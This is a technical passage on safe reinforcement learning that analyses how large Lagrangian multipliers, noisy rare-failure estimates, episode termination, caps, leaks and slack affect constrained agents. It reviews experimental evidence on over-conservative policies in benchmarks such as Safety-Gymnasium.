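With these constants, raising λ from 0 to 297 cuts the learning rate 100-fold under the first rule and about 2,550-fold under the second. Adaptive rates make a large multiplier less disruptive, but they do not give the reward more influence, because its contribution to each step shrinks by the same factor as the learning rate. Under the second rule, the survival term's contribution also starts to shrink once λ passes 6, because λ/(λ + 6)² is largest at λ = 6. A very large λ would therefore slow learning about safety as well as about the task.

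### Noise from rare failures

So far the gradients have been exact. In training, the algorithm estimates them from a limited number of episodes, and λ multiplies both the survival term and its estimation error.

Suppose the robot at the ledge uses its best margin and each batch contains 1,000 episodes. The estimated failure rate has a standard deviation of √(d(1 − d)/1,000), and the estimated penalty has λ* times that:

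| | d = 0.001 | d = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal multiplier λ* | 297 | 202,000 |
| Expected penalty | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation of estimated penalty | 0.30 | 6.4 |
| Batches with no failure | 37% | 99.9% |
| Estimated penalty in a batch with one failure | 0.30 | 202 |

The expected penalty is slightly smaller at the tighter limit, but its noise is more than 20 times as large. Bringing the noise back down to 0.30 would take about 460,000 episodes per batch.

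At d = 0.000001, almost every batch therefore contains no information about falling, and the reward alone moves the policy, slightly toward danger. About one batch in 1,000 contains a failure. For the two gradients to balance on average, the survival term in that batch has to be about 1,000 times as long as the reward term in an ordinary one. A single measurement of D can therefore make the survival term look negligible or dominant, depending on whether the batch contains a failure.

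Many implementations clip the gradient, shortening it if it exceeds a maximum length. If that maximum is 10 times the length of the reward gradient, clipping removes about 99% of the survival term's average effect in this example. Raising λ does not restore this effect, because the clipped gradient is already at its maximum length. As λ kept rising, the margin would shrink until failures became roughly 100 times as common as the limit allows.

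A cost critic can reduce the noise by learning from earlier episodes and near misses, but λ then multiplies the critic's errors. Cheng and colleagues point out that the gradients of learned critics are irregular early in training. With λ = 297, an error of 0.01 in the predicted failure probability changes an action's score by about 3 points, which may be more than the difference in reward between doing the task well and doing it badly.

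### Why the agent may stop trying

An oversized multiplier often leaves the optimum unchanged or makes it only slightly more cautious. It can still prevent training from reaching that optimum, because the policy changes gradually and has to pass through clumsy behaviour before it becomes skilled.

Consider a robot that is learning to walk with a failure limit of 0.001. It can stand still in complete safety for no reward. Its first attempts at walking return 5 on average and end in a fall 30% of the time. A skilled walk would return 100 and fail once in 10,000 episodes. The penalized score of each is J − λρ:

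| Behaviour | Score at λ = 10 | Score at λ = 297 |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0 | 0 |
| First attempts | 2 | −84 |
| Skilled walking | 100 | 99.97 |

Skilled walking has the highest score in both columns. At λ = 10, the first attempts at walking also score higher than standing still, so training can progress from standing still to first attempts to skilled walking. At λ = 297, every early attempt scores lower than standing still, so the updates make walking less probable. The first attempts score higher than standing still only when λ is below 5/0.3, or about 17. With a multiplier step size of 1, λ takes about 280,000 perfectly safe updates to fall from 297 to that level.

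Avoiding exploration makes this hard to reverse. Random actions cause falls, so a large λ favours policies with little randomness, and a robot that always stands still collects no new experience of walking. Its critics keep what they learned from the early falls, and training produces no evidence that a slower gait or a wider stance would have been safe. This is one way a very large penalty can hinder exploration, as Massiani and colleagues expected.

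Once the robot has reached this state, its episodes contain neither rewards nor failures, so both estimated gradients are close to zero and their ratio, D, means little. Measurements of D from earlier in training, while the robot still moves, can show whether the reward affects what it learns.

### When failure ends the episode

When a failure ends the episode, the agent loses the reward it would have received afterward, in addition to incurring the penalty set by λ. If that later reward would have been negative, ending the episode benefits the agent instead.

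For example, suppose an undiscounted episode lasts 200 steps and a fall would end it with 150 steps left. If the robot would have earned 1 per step, it loses 150 in reward by falling and also incurs the penalty λ. If it would have lost 1 per step, perhaps because the designer wanted it to hurry, falling avoids a loss of 150, so a penalty of 100 would still leave it 50 better off. If every fall comes with 150 steps left, adding 1 to the reward for each step lowers the optimal multiplier by 150, from 297 to 147 for example, or to zero if it was below 150.

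*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves an extreme version of this for an idealized agent that knows exactly how its environment behaves. The paper defines death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and takes no further actions. For an agent that maximizes expected reward, this is equivalent to entering a state with a reward of 0 forever. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available. If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, it avoids such actions. Shifting the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore reverses the agent's behaviour. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect behaviour in ordinary problems, but it does here because the reward after death stays at 0.

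The theorems of Martin and colleagues concern a theoretical agent, but a training algorithm creates the same incentive if it assigns no value to the time after an episode terminates. The penalty theory of Massiani and colleagues is consistent with this, since adding positive rewards in states from which the agent can still avoid failure never raises the threshold penalty p* and may lower it.

Many simulated walking tasks give a fixed bonus for every step the robot stays upright. This reduces the multiplier that the constraint needs, but survival terms can still displace the task reward, because a robot that stands still receives the full bonus. The bonus also complicates the test for dominance. It is part of J, so ∇J may be large only because it also points towards staying upright. A designer who wants to know whether the agent is still learning the task should leave the bonus out of ∇J when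 computing D.

A negative reward per step discourages the robot from standing still but can encourage it to fall. Standing still for 200 steps at −1 per step gives a total reward of −200, so falling at once is better whenever λ is below about 200. Safety Gym experiments such as those of Stooke and colleagues do not show this interaction because touching a hazard does not end the episode.

### Strict priority for survival

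As λ goes to infinity, any reduction in failure probability outweighs any gain in reward, so reward matters only when choosing between equally safe policies. Such an objective is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) derives lexicographic objectives from axioms about rational preference, with AI safety as one motivation.

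Giving survival strict priority over return differs from limiting the probability of failure. Suppose one policy fails with probability 0.0005 and returns 10, while another fails with probability 0.0006 and returns 100. Both satisfy a limit of 0.001, so the constrained problem selects the second for its higher return. A lexicographic objective, which compares returns only when failure probabilities are equal, selects the first. So does any multiplier above 90/0.0001, or 900,000.

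How much reward the agent loses depends on whether several margins tie for safest. If the gust at the ledge never exceeds 1, every margin of at least 1 is completely safe, and the robot chooses the narrowest of these because it earns the most reward. It would do the same with a limit of d = 0. If the gust follows a bell curve, a wider margin is always slightly safer, so no margin is safest. Under strict priority, the robot then moves ever further from the ledge, and the reward has no influence.

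Raising λ in the rescaled update does not reproduce even the tie-breaking, because the reward's share, 1/(1 + λ), goes to zero even among equally safe policies. An algorithm has to treat the two objectives separately to preserve the tie-breaking. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed methods that maximize the first objective and then maximize the second without giving up any of the first. They proved that these methods converge to lexicographically optimal policies and applied them to safety constraints.

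*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a different aim, to improve reward while keeping the cost at its limit, but its method shows how an update can preserve the harmless part of the reward gradient. It splits ∇J into a part parallel to ∇J_C and a part perpendicular to it. A small step along the perpendicular part leaves the cost unchanged to first order. For example, if ∇J is (3, 4) and ∇J_C is (1, 0), the perpendicular part is (0, 4), and the agent can follow it at full strength. The rescaled Lagrangian update at λ = 297 is about (−0.99, 0.013), which shrinks the perpendicular component from 4 to 0.013. However, the split depends on an accurate estimate of ∇J_C, and it can't help the robot at the ledge, because a policy with a single parameter has no perpendicular direction.

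Strict priority is also fragile when risks are estimated. Two equally safe policies will rarely have exactly the same estimated failure probability, so even a tiny estimation error can determine which one is chosen, however much their rewards differ. A practical algorithm needs to treat risks within some tolerance as equal, which lets the agent accept slightly more risk for more reward.

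## What experiments show about over-cautious policies

An agent trained with a large multiplier λ may earn little reward because no policy that meets the failure limit can earn much. It may also earn little because training has made it more cautious than the limit requires, or less skilled than it could be within that limit. The learning curves can look the same in both cases, but only the second, where the loss of reward is unnecessary, is over-conservatism.

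### Necessary and excess loss

The necessary loss is the gap between the best return without a limit and J*(d), the best return within the limit d. No algorithm can avoid it. The excess loss is the gap between J*(d) and the return of the policy that training produced.

Suppose the best possible return is 100 without a limit on failure, 80 at a failure probability of 0.01 and 70 at 0.001. The limit is 0.01, and training produces a policy that fails with probability 0.001 and returns 30. The necessary loss is 20 and the excess loss is 50. Of the excess, 10 points come from being ten times safer than required, and the other 40 from doing the task worse than an equally safe policy could. With perfect training, an oversized multiplier would cause only the 10-point loss. It can also cause the larger loss if penalties for early mistakes stop the agent from learning the task.

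Nobody knows J*(d) for a realistic task, so researchers compare a policy with the best others they can find. If another policy earns more and also meets the limit, some of the loss is excess. If they find no such policy, some of the loss may still be excess, because a better algorithm might find one.

### Eight tasks at two cost limits

Spoor and colleagues made this comparison with 2,480 PPO training runs of 35 million steps each. Their eight tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In four, a point-like robot navigates among hazards, and in the other four, a simulated legged robot runs as fast as it can under a speed limit.

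The map of return against cost used 2,000 of the runs, with ten random seeds for each of the 25 fixed multipliers. The other 480 compared three ways of setting λ at two cost limits per task: the fixed value that the map indicated for that limit, the ordinary gradient update, and a PID controller. The table gives the average return for four of the tasks, with the average cost in brackets.

| Task | Cost limit | Best fixed λ | Gradient update | PID |
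|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 23.8 (25.5) | 22.8 (25.5) | 24.7 (30.8) |
| PointGoal1 | 10 | 5.8 (8.5) | 6.6 (9.1) | 22.3 (27.5) |
| PointCircle1 | 25 | 45.2 (4.8) | 41.8 (19.9) | 46.1 (23.4) |
| PointCircle1 | 10 | 43.4 (3.9) | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.3 (4.1) |
| PointButton1 | 25 | 3.8 (14.1) | 5.6 (26.7) | 5.4 (24.9) |
| PointButton1 | 10 | 0.3 (11.4) | 0.5 (7.8) | 3.8 (15.6) |
| Ant | 25 | −2,602 (0.5) | 3,387 (27.8) | 3,332 (18.6) |
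| Ant | 400 | 4,023 (506) | 2,727 (323) | 2,204 (377) |

On PointGoal1, where the robot steers towards goals among hazards, tightening the cost limit from 25 to 10 cut the gradient method's return from 22.8 to 6.6. The best fixed multiplier did no better, so by that comparison the drop was necessary and not a sign of over-caution. PID kept a return of 22.3 only by incurring almost three times the allowed cost.

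The PID controller probably raised λ too slowly to reach its best value before training ended. Its gains were K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and K_D = 0, while the gradient update used a step size of 0.035, 350 times K_I. If λ changes once per batch of 20,000 steps, a run contains 1,750 updates, and a steady violation of 17.5 would add only about 3 to λ. Since λ started at 1, it would end near 4, below the best fixed value for this limit, 4.67. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark, warns that λ changes slowly and performance suffers when K_P is too small. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one set of gains.

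PID did much better on a different benchmark, *HASARD* (2025), in which agents see their surroundings only as images. The ordinary Lagrangian version of PPO stayed close to the cost limits but often earned the lowest reward of all the methods. The PID version consistently met the limits and usually outperformed the other baselines. Where it earned more within the same limit, part of the ordinary method's loss was excess. The ordinary method also earned less reward under tighter limits, but this alone cannot separate excess loss from necessary loss, because J*(d) also falls as the limit tightens.

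No method lost much return at the tighter limit on PointCircle1, where the robot circles within boundaries. At the looser limit, the gradient method showed some excess loss, as the fixed multiplier earned 3.4 points more with a much lower constraint cost. The gradient method's returns had a standard deviation of 10.3 across seeds, compared with 1.1 for the fixed multiplier, so a few bad runs may account for the difference.

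The largest excess loss in the study occurred on the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot. At a limit of 25, a fixed multiplier of 1.28 produced an average return of −2,602, while PID had a return of 3,332 within the same limit. Results with the fixed multiplier varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 6,697. Because λ was constant, its growth could not have caused the loss.

Gradient balancing, which Spoor and colleagues adopted from Stooke and colleagues, may explain this result, because it lets a fixed multiplier λ above 1 keep pushing the cost down even when the robot is well inside the limit. The four speed-limit tasks fit this explanation. At a limit of 25, the fixed multipliers were between 1.11 and 1.70, and the costs ended between 0.5 and 6.3. At a limit of 400, the multipliers were between 0.07 and 0.79, and the costs ended between 284 and 506. The navigation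 tasks fit less well, since PointGoal1 ended at a cost of 25.5 with a multiplier of 2.31.

These experiments provide little evidence about windup under a survival constraint. Their costs count contact with hazards or time spent over a speed limit, not fatal failures, and their cost limits of 10 or more allow λ to fall substantially when costs are low.

The necessary loss that Spoor and colleagues measured also depends on the learning algorithm. When they replaced PPO with SAC in a preliminary test on PointCircle1, using 15 fixed multipliers and five seeds, they got a worse trade-off between return and cost. The true J*(d) of a task does not depend on the algorithm, so a curve mapped with one algorithm can only be a lower bound on it.

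### A limit of zero

In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) tested a constraint that gives each episode a cost budget b and requires the expected cost above that budget to be exactly zero. An episode that stays within its budget counts as zero excess, however far below the budget it stays, so episodes under budget cannot offset episodes over it, and the measured violation is never negative.

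Their agent, UCP, is a modified version of SAC that observes how much of its budget remains. It trains on budgets from 0 to 30, with a separate multiplier for each of 31 starting budgets. The update rule for each multiplier is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(average excess − ε))

where ε is a small tolerance. With ε = 0, λ can never fall. Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared different tolerances on CarGoal1, where a simulated car drives to goals among hazards. The table gives average returns over five seeds, with average costs in brackets.

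| Budget b | ε = 0 | ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3 (0.8) | 26.2 (1.5) |
| 5 | 26.8 (1.1) | 30.1 (2.2) |
| 15 | 31.7 (4.7) | 32.2 (6.4) |
| 25 | 32.8 (10.0) | 33.3 (11.0) |

With a budget of zero, a tolerance of one millionth nearly doubled both the return and the cost, so some of the extra return came from the agent taking more risk.

A mixture of policies gives a rough estimate of the excess loss at ε = 0. With a budget of 5, the same trained agent returned 26.8 at a cost of 1.1. If a stationary car earns nothing and incurs no cost, using that policy in 73% of episodes and standing still in the rest would return about 19.5 at a cost of 0.8. With a budget of zero, the agent had the same cost but returned only 13.3, so at least 6 points of the loss were unnecessary at that level of risk. The estimate is imprecise because the 95% intervals on the two costs are ±0.3 and ±0.5.

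Moghimi and Ávila Pires attribute the improvement to λ being able to decrease. This explanation is hard to accept if η multiplies the violation directly, as in the formula, because a million updates without excess cost would lower λ by only η in total. It would be more plausible with an optimizer such as Adam, which enlarges small but consistent gradients, so even a tolerance of one millionth could move λ by nearly a full step. The comparison shows that the rule for updating λ affected the return. It reports return and cost but not λ, so it does not show how far λ fell or how the rule affected the return.

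At larger budgets, the tolerance hardly mattered. With b = 25, the return rose only from 32.8 to 33.3, although λ still could not fall at ε = 0. An agent with a large budget can learn to drive before it risks exceeding that budget, so λ is less likely to rise.

Another test produced an agent that did almost nothing while well inside its budget. When Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained with only four starting budgets and four multipliers, the agent earned a return of 0.1 at a cost of 0.5 on a budget of 5. With 31 of each, it earned 30.1 at a cost of 2.2. Both average costs were below the budget, so nearly all of the difference in return was excess loss. It is unclear how much of this was due to the multiplier, because the four training budgets were 0, 10, 20 and 30, and the agent had never trained on a budget of 5.

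A harder driving task, CarGoal2, adds fragile vases to the hazards. Moghimi and Ávila Pires gave the agent separate budgets for entering hazards, touching vases and moving vases, each with its own multiplier. When all three budgets were zero, the agent returned −0.33 at a total cost of 4.3. With looser budgets, it returned 5.2 at a total cost of 2.8. The costs are uncertain enough that the two may be equal, but the agent with zero budgets had a lower return and was not measurably safer. This suggests that it failed to learn the task, since extra caution would have reduced the cost.

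### How much of the loss was really necessary?

The car's results cast doubt on how much return the robot had to give up in PointGoal1. With ε at one millionth, reducing the car's budget from 25 to 5 lowered its average cost from 11.0 to 2.2 and its return only from 33.3 to 30.1. In Spoor and colleagues' experiment, reducing the cost from 25.5 to 8.5 lowered the return from 23.8 to 5.8.

The robots differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Moghimi and Ávila Pires also compared their agent with several Lagrangian methods at the usual cost limit of 25, and its return was far higher than any of theirs on all sixteen navigation tasks. This suggests that Spoor and colleagues' experiments with fixed multipliers found the best return PPO could learn with a constant penalty, which may be well below the best possible return. Some of the loss of return that seemed necessary on PointGoal1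 may therefore be avoidable.

UCP has other advantages besides its constraint. Its critics predict the whole range of possible outcomes instead of only the average, and it learns from rewards over ten steps at a time. To isolate the constraint, Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained two versions of the agent with a fixed budget of 25. One limited the average cost to 25, while the other penalized only the cost above 25 in each episode:

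| Constraint | Return | Average cost | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% |
| Cost above the budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |

The second agent was over-conservative if the designer would have accepted an average cost of 25, because it gave up 6.7 points unnecessarily. But it was still slightly too risky if every episode had to stay within 25. Judging excess loss by a looser constraint than the one used in training can make a correctly trained agent look too cautious.

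### Agents that ignored their goals

Collisions are more like survival failures than the accumulated costs in Safety-Gymnasium are. In *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) trained teams of simulated robots to reach goals without colliding with each other or with obstacles. (This group is different from the one that used a weighted average of violations and the one that developed the ADRC multiplier.) They measured safety as the share of agents that stayed safe for a whole episode, or 1 minus the failure probability per agent.

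The standard code for Zhang and colleagues' Lagrangian baseline updates λ with a step size of only 0.0000001. Over 100,000 updates, a constant violation of 1 would raise λ by just 0.01, so λ stays close to its starting value. They tried starting values of 1 and 5, trained each version with three random seeds, and tested it from 32 starting positions.

With λ = 1, the agents generally did well at their tasks but often collided. With λ = 5, they were safer but performed much worse. The difference was clearest in a task where three agents had to pass through a narrow corridor and occupy three goals. At λ = 1, they left one agent behind. Zhang and colleagues write that at λ = 5 the agents "forget the goal entirely and only focus on safety". Agents trained with their own method, which has no multiplier, reached all three goals, and 97.9% of them stayed safe. The task could therefore be done at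 a high level of safety, so most of the performance lost by ignoring the goals was unnecessary.

The scale of the penalty helps explain this behaviour. At each step, every agent loses reward equal to about 0.01 times the distance between a goal and the nearest agent. In a corridor area one unit wide, this adds up to about 2 at most over an episode of 128 steps. Violations are defined so that every unsafe step has a value of at least 0.5, which makes the penalty for a single unsafe step at least 0.5 at λ = 1 and at least 2.5 at λ = 5. At λ = 5, an agent could therefore lose more from one moment of contact than from ignoring its goal for the whole episode.

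Random actions make some collisions almost unavoidable in a narrow corridor, so at λ = 5 early attempts to pass through may score worse than staying put. This explanation, which also applied to the robot learning to walk, is better than Zhang and colleagues' view that the penalty changed which policy was optimal. A policy that never collides incurs no penalty at any λ, so their view cannot be the whole explanation if the agents can reach their goals without collisions.

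λ barely changed in this experiment, so the results show what an oversized multiplier does but not how it becomes oversized. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version with a step size of 0.003, the smallest that did not lead the agents to ignore collisions altogether. On the three-agent navigation tasks, this version performed worst of all the methods, and its training curves were less stable than those of their own method. They attribute the instability to λ, which keeps rising and makes the policy gradients grow with it. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an earlier paper on single agents, gives the same explanation.

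*Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) studies agents that first learn from recorded data and then continue training in the environment. According to the paper, a badly chosen initial λ can cause either many violations or stalled training. Its example compares a well-chosen value with zero, which is too low, so it provides no direct evidence about a multiplier that starts too high.

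### A large penalty that agrees with the task

A large penalty can slow learning even when it does not reward inaction. In *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025), agents must collect data and then reach their final positions before time runs out. An agent that does nothing fails, so both the failure penalty and the task reward encourage it to act.

The paper compares three versions of PPO by the number of steps that the agents needed to finish, counting a failed episode as the full time limit. Each average covers 30 runs, with ten random seeds and three sets of training settings:

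| Penalty for failing to finish | Average steps |
|---|---|
| Large fixed penalty | 105.8 |
| None | 27.8 |
| Lagrangian | 18.1 |

The large fixed penalty led to poor convergence and by far the slowest agents. Over-caution is an unlikely cause, because agents could not avoid the penalty by standing still. More likely, a few failed episodes changed the estimated gradient so much that they hid smaller differences between faster and slower ways of finishing. The Lagrangian version learned more slowly at first than the version without a penalty but ended with the fastest agents. A failure penalty of the right size can therefore help an agent learn its task.

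### Direct evidence of dominance

Direct evidence that the survival term dominates the reward requires measuring the gradients of both, since low return alone does not show it. Spoor and colleagues' balanced update gives an approximate measurement because its multiplier estimates the dominance ratio D, though gradient noise affects the estimate.

On PointButton1, where the robot has to press buttons, the best fixed multiplier for a cost limit of 10 was 7.95. This gave the reward 11% of the total weight, so it could turn the update by at most about 7 degrees from the direction that reduced cost fastest. The average return was 0.3. With the looser limit of 25, the best multiplier was 4.33, the reward had 19% of the weight and the average return was 3.8.

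The cost gradient dominates here, but that is not clear evidence of over-conservatism. Even with a multiplier of 7.95, the robot's cost was 11.4, slightly above the limit. A smaller multiplier would probably have increased the return by exceeding the limit further. The cost gradient can therefore dominate while the agent is still too risky, because satisfying the constraint can require a large multiplier.

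Zhang and colleagues raised λ from 1 to 5 while keeping everything else the same, and the agents stopped pursuing their goals. This strongly suggests that the survival terms dominated, although they did not measure the gradients. Peng and colleagues tested integral separation under a failure limit of 0.001, and their results link lost reward to the build-up of λ itself. *HASARD* shows only that the ordinary Lagrangian method often earned little reward, which could have other causes, such as the fluctuations in λ that the paper describes.

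## Relaxing the constraint with caps, slack and moving limits

A designer can restrain the multiplier λ directly, by capping it or letting it decay, or indirectly, by changing the failure limit d during training. Capping or decay usually changes the constraint the final policy meets, often by a large factor when d is close to zero. A temporary change to d doesn't change the final constraint, but it affects how often the agent fails while it learns.

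### What a cap does to the constraint

Suppose that training may not raise λ above a cap, Λ. For a fixed policy, the multiplier's update lowers L = J − λ(J_C − d). If the policy exceeds the limit, L is lowest at λ = Λ. If the policy has room to spare, L is lowest at λ = 0. The policy that does best against this response maximizes

J − Λ max(0, J_C − d)

The agent may therefore exceed the limit at a price of Λ per unit. An equivalent form uses a slack variable s, the amount by which the limit gives way:

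maximize J − Λs subject to J_C ≤ d + s and s ≥ 0

The two forms agree because the best slack is always the smallest one that covers the violation.

If Λ is above the right multiplier λ*, any violation loses more than it gains, so the cap does not change the best policy. If Λ is below λ*, the best policy takes more risk until the slope of the curve J* has fallen to Λ. For the robot choosing its distance from a ledge, that slope is 1/φ(m), so a cap of 297 produces a margin of 3.09 and a failure probability of 0.001. The robot chooses the same margin if the stated limit is 0.000001:

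| Cap Λ | Margin m | Failure probability | Multiple of the stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.66 | 0.048 | 48,000 |
| 100 | 2.72 | 0.0033 | 3,300 |
| 297 | 3.09 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 4.07 | 0.000023 | 23 |
| 202,000 or more | 4.75 | 0.000001 | 1 |

A cap that is slightly too low can also make the constraint ineffective. Suppose an agent can stay put for a return of 0, or take a prize worth 10 and then certainly fail. If it takes the prize with probability θ, its return is 10θ and its failure probability is θ, so λ* is 10. With a limit of 0.001 and a cap of 9, the score when θ exceeds the limit is 10θ − 9(θ − 0.001). This rises with θ, so the agent always takes the prize. With a cap of 11, the score is highest at θ = 0.001, so the agent meets the limit.

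A fixed penalty of 11 for every failure would instead make the agent stay put every time. The capped problem does better because it penalizes only risk above the limit, so the score peaks at the limit. But the agent can learn to reach that peak only while λ can move above and below 10. Once λ stays at its cap, the agent faces an ordinary problem with a fixed penalty, which, as Moskovitz and colleagues point out, always has a deterministic optimal policy.

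A cap also limits windup. In the earlier example of 20 unsafe updates, with λ* = 2 and d = 0.001, a cap of 3 would shorten the recovery from 3,000 safe updates to 1,000. But choosing such a cap requires a good estimate of λ*. With a cap of 1.5, the policy would violate the limit permanently, and a cap of 100 would make no difference.

Some methods cap the multiplier implicitly. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the multiplier with a penalty that grows as the cost approaches its limit. A logarithmic penalty would become infinitely steep at the limit, so to keep training stable, the method continues it as a straight line of slope τ once the cost comes within 1/τ² of the limit. The penalty's slope acts as the multiplier, which therefore never exceeds τ. With τ = 297, the straight part begins 0.000011 below the limit.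 If the failure limit is 0.000001, even a failure probability of zero is within that distance, so the robot at the ledge would always be on the straight part and would again fail with probability 0.001.

### A leaking multiplier

The leaky update subtracts a small fraction of λ at every step:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d − ελ))

where ε sets the strength of the leak. While λ is positive, it stops changing only when

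J_C = d + ελ

The policy therefore settles above the limit by ελ. This is the solution of a problem in which slack has a quadratic cost:

maximize J − s²/(2ε) subject to J_C ≤ d + s

Adding a multiplier λ for this constraint turns the objective into J − s²/(2ε) − λ(J_C − d − s). For a given λ, the best slack satisfies s/ε = λ, so s = ελ. Substituting this value leaves J − λ(J_C − d) + ελ²/2, and gradient descent on λ gives the leaky update.

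A cap penalizes even the smallest violation at Λ per unit, while a leak's penalty per unit is s/ε, which starts at zero and rises with the violation. A sufficiently high cap therefore preserves the original constraint, but a leak always permits some violation if the constraint's multiplier in the original problem is positive. At the ledge, with d = 0.000001 and ε also 0.000001, λ settles at about 530 and the robot fails with probability 0.00053, which is 530 times the limit.

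Zhang, Lin and colleagues used a weighted average of past violations, which is equivalent to a leaky update. If λ is K_I times this average, with no proportional term, their rule is the leaky update with η = wK_I and ε = 1/K_I. The persistent violation in their method is the slack ελ.

The leak allows this slack but speeds up recovery. In the example of 20 unsafe updates, again with d = 0.001 and η = 1, a leak of ε = 0.001 lets the multiplier fall from about 5 to 2 in roughly 690 safe updates instead of 3,000. But if 2 is still the right multiplier at the higher risk, the policy settles at a failure probability of 0.003, three times the limit.

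A weaker leak would keep the violation small but hardly speed up recovery. Suppose the designer accepts a final violation of a tenth of d, so that ελ* = 0.1d. When λ is ten times λ*, the leak adds d to each decrease in λ, which is already d under a perfectly safe policy. Recovery is then only twice as fast, and the advantage shrinks as λ approaches λ*.

When d is zero, the leak lets λ fall by multiplying it by 1 − ηε at each safe update. Like the weighted average, this brings failures back in a problem with a threshold penalty p*. If λ then stays close to p*, the average failure probability must be about εp* to balance the leak. For p* = 13 and ε = 0.0001, that probability is about 0.0013 instead of the zero the designer asked for.

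Leaks also damp oscillations. In the frictionless example, where the return rises linearly with risk, a leak adds friction of αε to the oscillator equation and moves the resting point up by ελ*. With α = 0.01, removing the oscillation completely would take ε = 20. A leak that large is useless when the constraint is on a failure probability, because any λ* above 0.05 would require a violation of more than 1. Proportional control adds friction without moving the resting point.

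### Letting the algorithm choose the slack

With a cap or a leak, the designer may not realize that the limit has changed. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make the change deliberate. The designer states a nominal limit, which may be infeasible, and a cost function h(s) for relaxing it by s. The algorithm then looks for a resilient equilibrium, where the return gained from a little more slack equals the extra relaxation cost:

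slope of J* at d + s = h′(s)

As s grows, the slope of J* never rises and h′ never falls, so the two sides can be equal. If h is strictly convex, they are equal at only one value of s. The left-hand side is the multiplier of the relaxed problem, so λ = h′(s). With the cost h(s) = αs², the slack is λ/(2α), the same as for a leak with ε = 1/(2α).

Adding slack to the limit, at a cost, keeps the multiplier λ finite even when no policy meets the nominal limit. Suppose the safest policy fails with probability 0.002 and the limit is 0.001. With a quadratic relaxation cost and α = 100,000, the slack must be at least 0.001, so λ settles at 200 or slightly more, depending on how much extra risk is worth taking. Ding and colleagues prove a general bound on λ that requires only that some policy meet the relaxed limit with a margin, for some amount of slack. This is easier to satisfy than Slater's condition,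 because the slack in this condition can be as large as needed.

Their basic algorithm, ResPG-PD, updates the policy, the slack and the multiplier together. For a single failure limit, the last two updates are

s ← s + η(λ − h′(s))

λ ← λ + η(J_C − d − s)

with s and λ kept within fixed ranges. The slack rises while the multiplier exceeds the marginal cost of relaxation. A second algorithm, ResOPG-PD, adds optimistic updates. In problems with finitely many states and actions, Ding and colleagues prove that the average shortfall and violation of the basic algorithm shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T updates. For the optimistic one, they prove under further conditions that the latest policy converges too. Both guarantees measure violation against the relaxed limit d + s. A violation of zero in these theorems is therefore compatible with any amount of failure that the cost function permits.

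Their first experiment used a random problem with 20 states and 5 actions, a step size of 0.2, and a relaxation cost h(s) = αs² with α at 0.03, 0.2 and 1. A larger α led to less relaxation, as intended. The optimistic algorithm converged in all three cases, but the basic one did not converge at α = 0.03. A simplified calculation with the policy held fixed suggests why. The slack and the multiplier then behave like an oscillator damped by the curvature of h, and they converge only when α exceeds half the step size, which is 0.1 here. Lowering α to relax the constraint more therefore also makes the basic algorithm harder to stabilize.

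Another experiment tests the method's main purpose. A robot earned reward for time spent in one area of a grid and had to spend minimum amounts of time in two others, but the minimums were too high to meet. Without relaxation, the algorithm produced a policy that never monitored the rewarded area. ResOPG-PD with α = 0.08 divided the robot's time among all three areas and earned more reward. This is a clear case of infeasible constraints displacing the task, though a mild one, because violating a constraint means spending too little time in an area rather than crashing.

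Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon introduced the method for supervised learning in *Resilient Constrained Learning*. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) applies it to forecasting models, because a designer may set loss limits that no choice of parameters can meet. A model that misses such a limit is less accurate than planned, which is again much less serious than a fatal failure.

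### Learning how fast the multiplier should move

*Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (Calian et al., 2020) also considers limits that designers have set incorrectly, perhaps because they had no simulator to check them in. Its method, MetaL, adjusts the multiplier's step size η during training using a meta-gradient, which measures how a training setting affects the result of later learning. The algorithm takes an ordinary training step, calculates a loss on further data, and differentiates that loss back through the step to find whether a larger or smaller η would have reduced it.

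They scored policies by

J − 1,000 × max(0, J_C − d)

and included limits that no policy could meet. Across four simulated control domains, MetaL consistently outperformed the baselines.

The score has the same form as the capped problem, with Λ = 1,000. Under this score, the best robot at the ledge would fail with probability 0.00027 even if its limit were 0.000001. A weight of 1,000 makes the constraint soft whenever λ* exceeds 1,000. Calian and colleagues intend their method for violations that are undesirable but not catastrophic, so the weight is reasonable for their purpose, though it would be a poor choice for a fatal constraint.

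Changing the step size η relaxes the constraint less predictably than adding slack. For any positive η, the update still stops only where the policy meets the limit or λ is zero. A small η can leave λ too low at the end of training, and the remaining violation then depends on how long training lasted. The designer never specifies this violation in advance, either as a probability or as a penalty.

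### Limits that change during training

A schedule can temporarily tighten or loosen the limit and still end at the designer's target. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) describe a method called Simmer, which starts with a strict limit and gradually loosens it to the target. They had observed that smaller cost budgets led to smaller bursts of cost early in training, and suggest that the policy quickly learns which actions are extremely unsafe.

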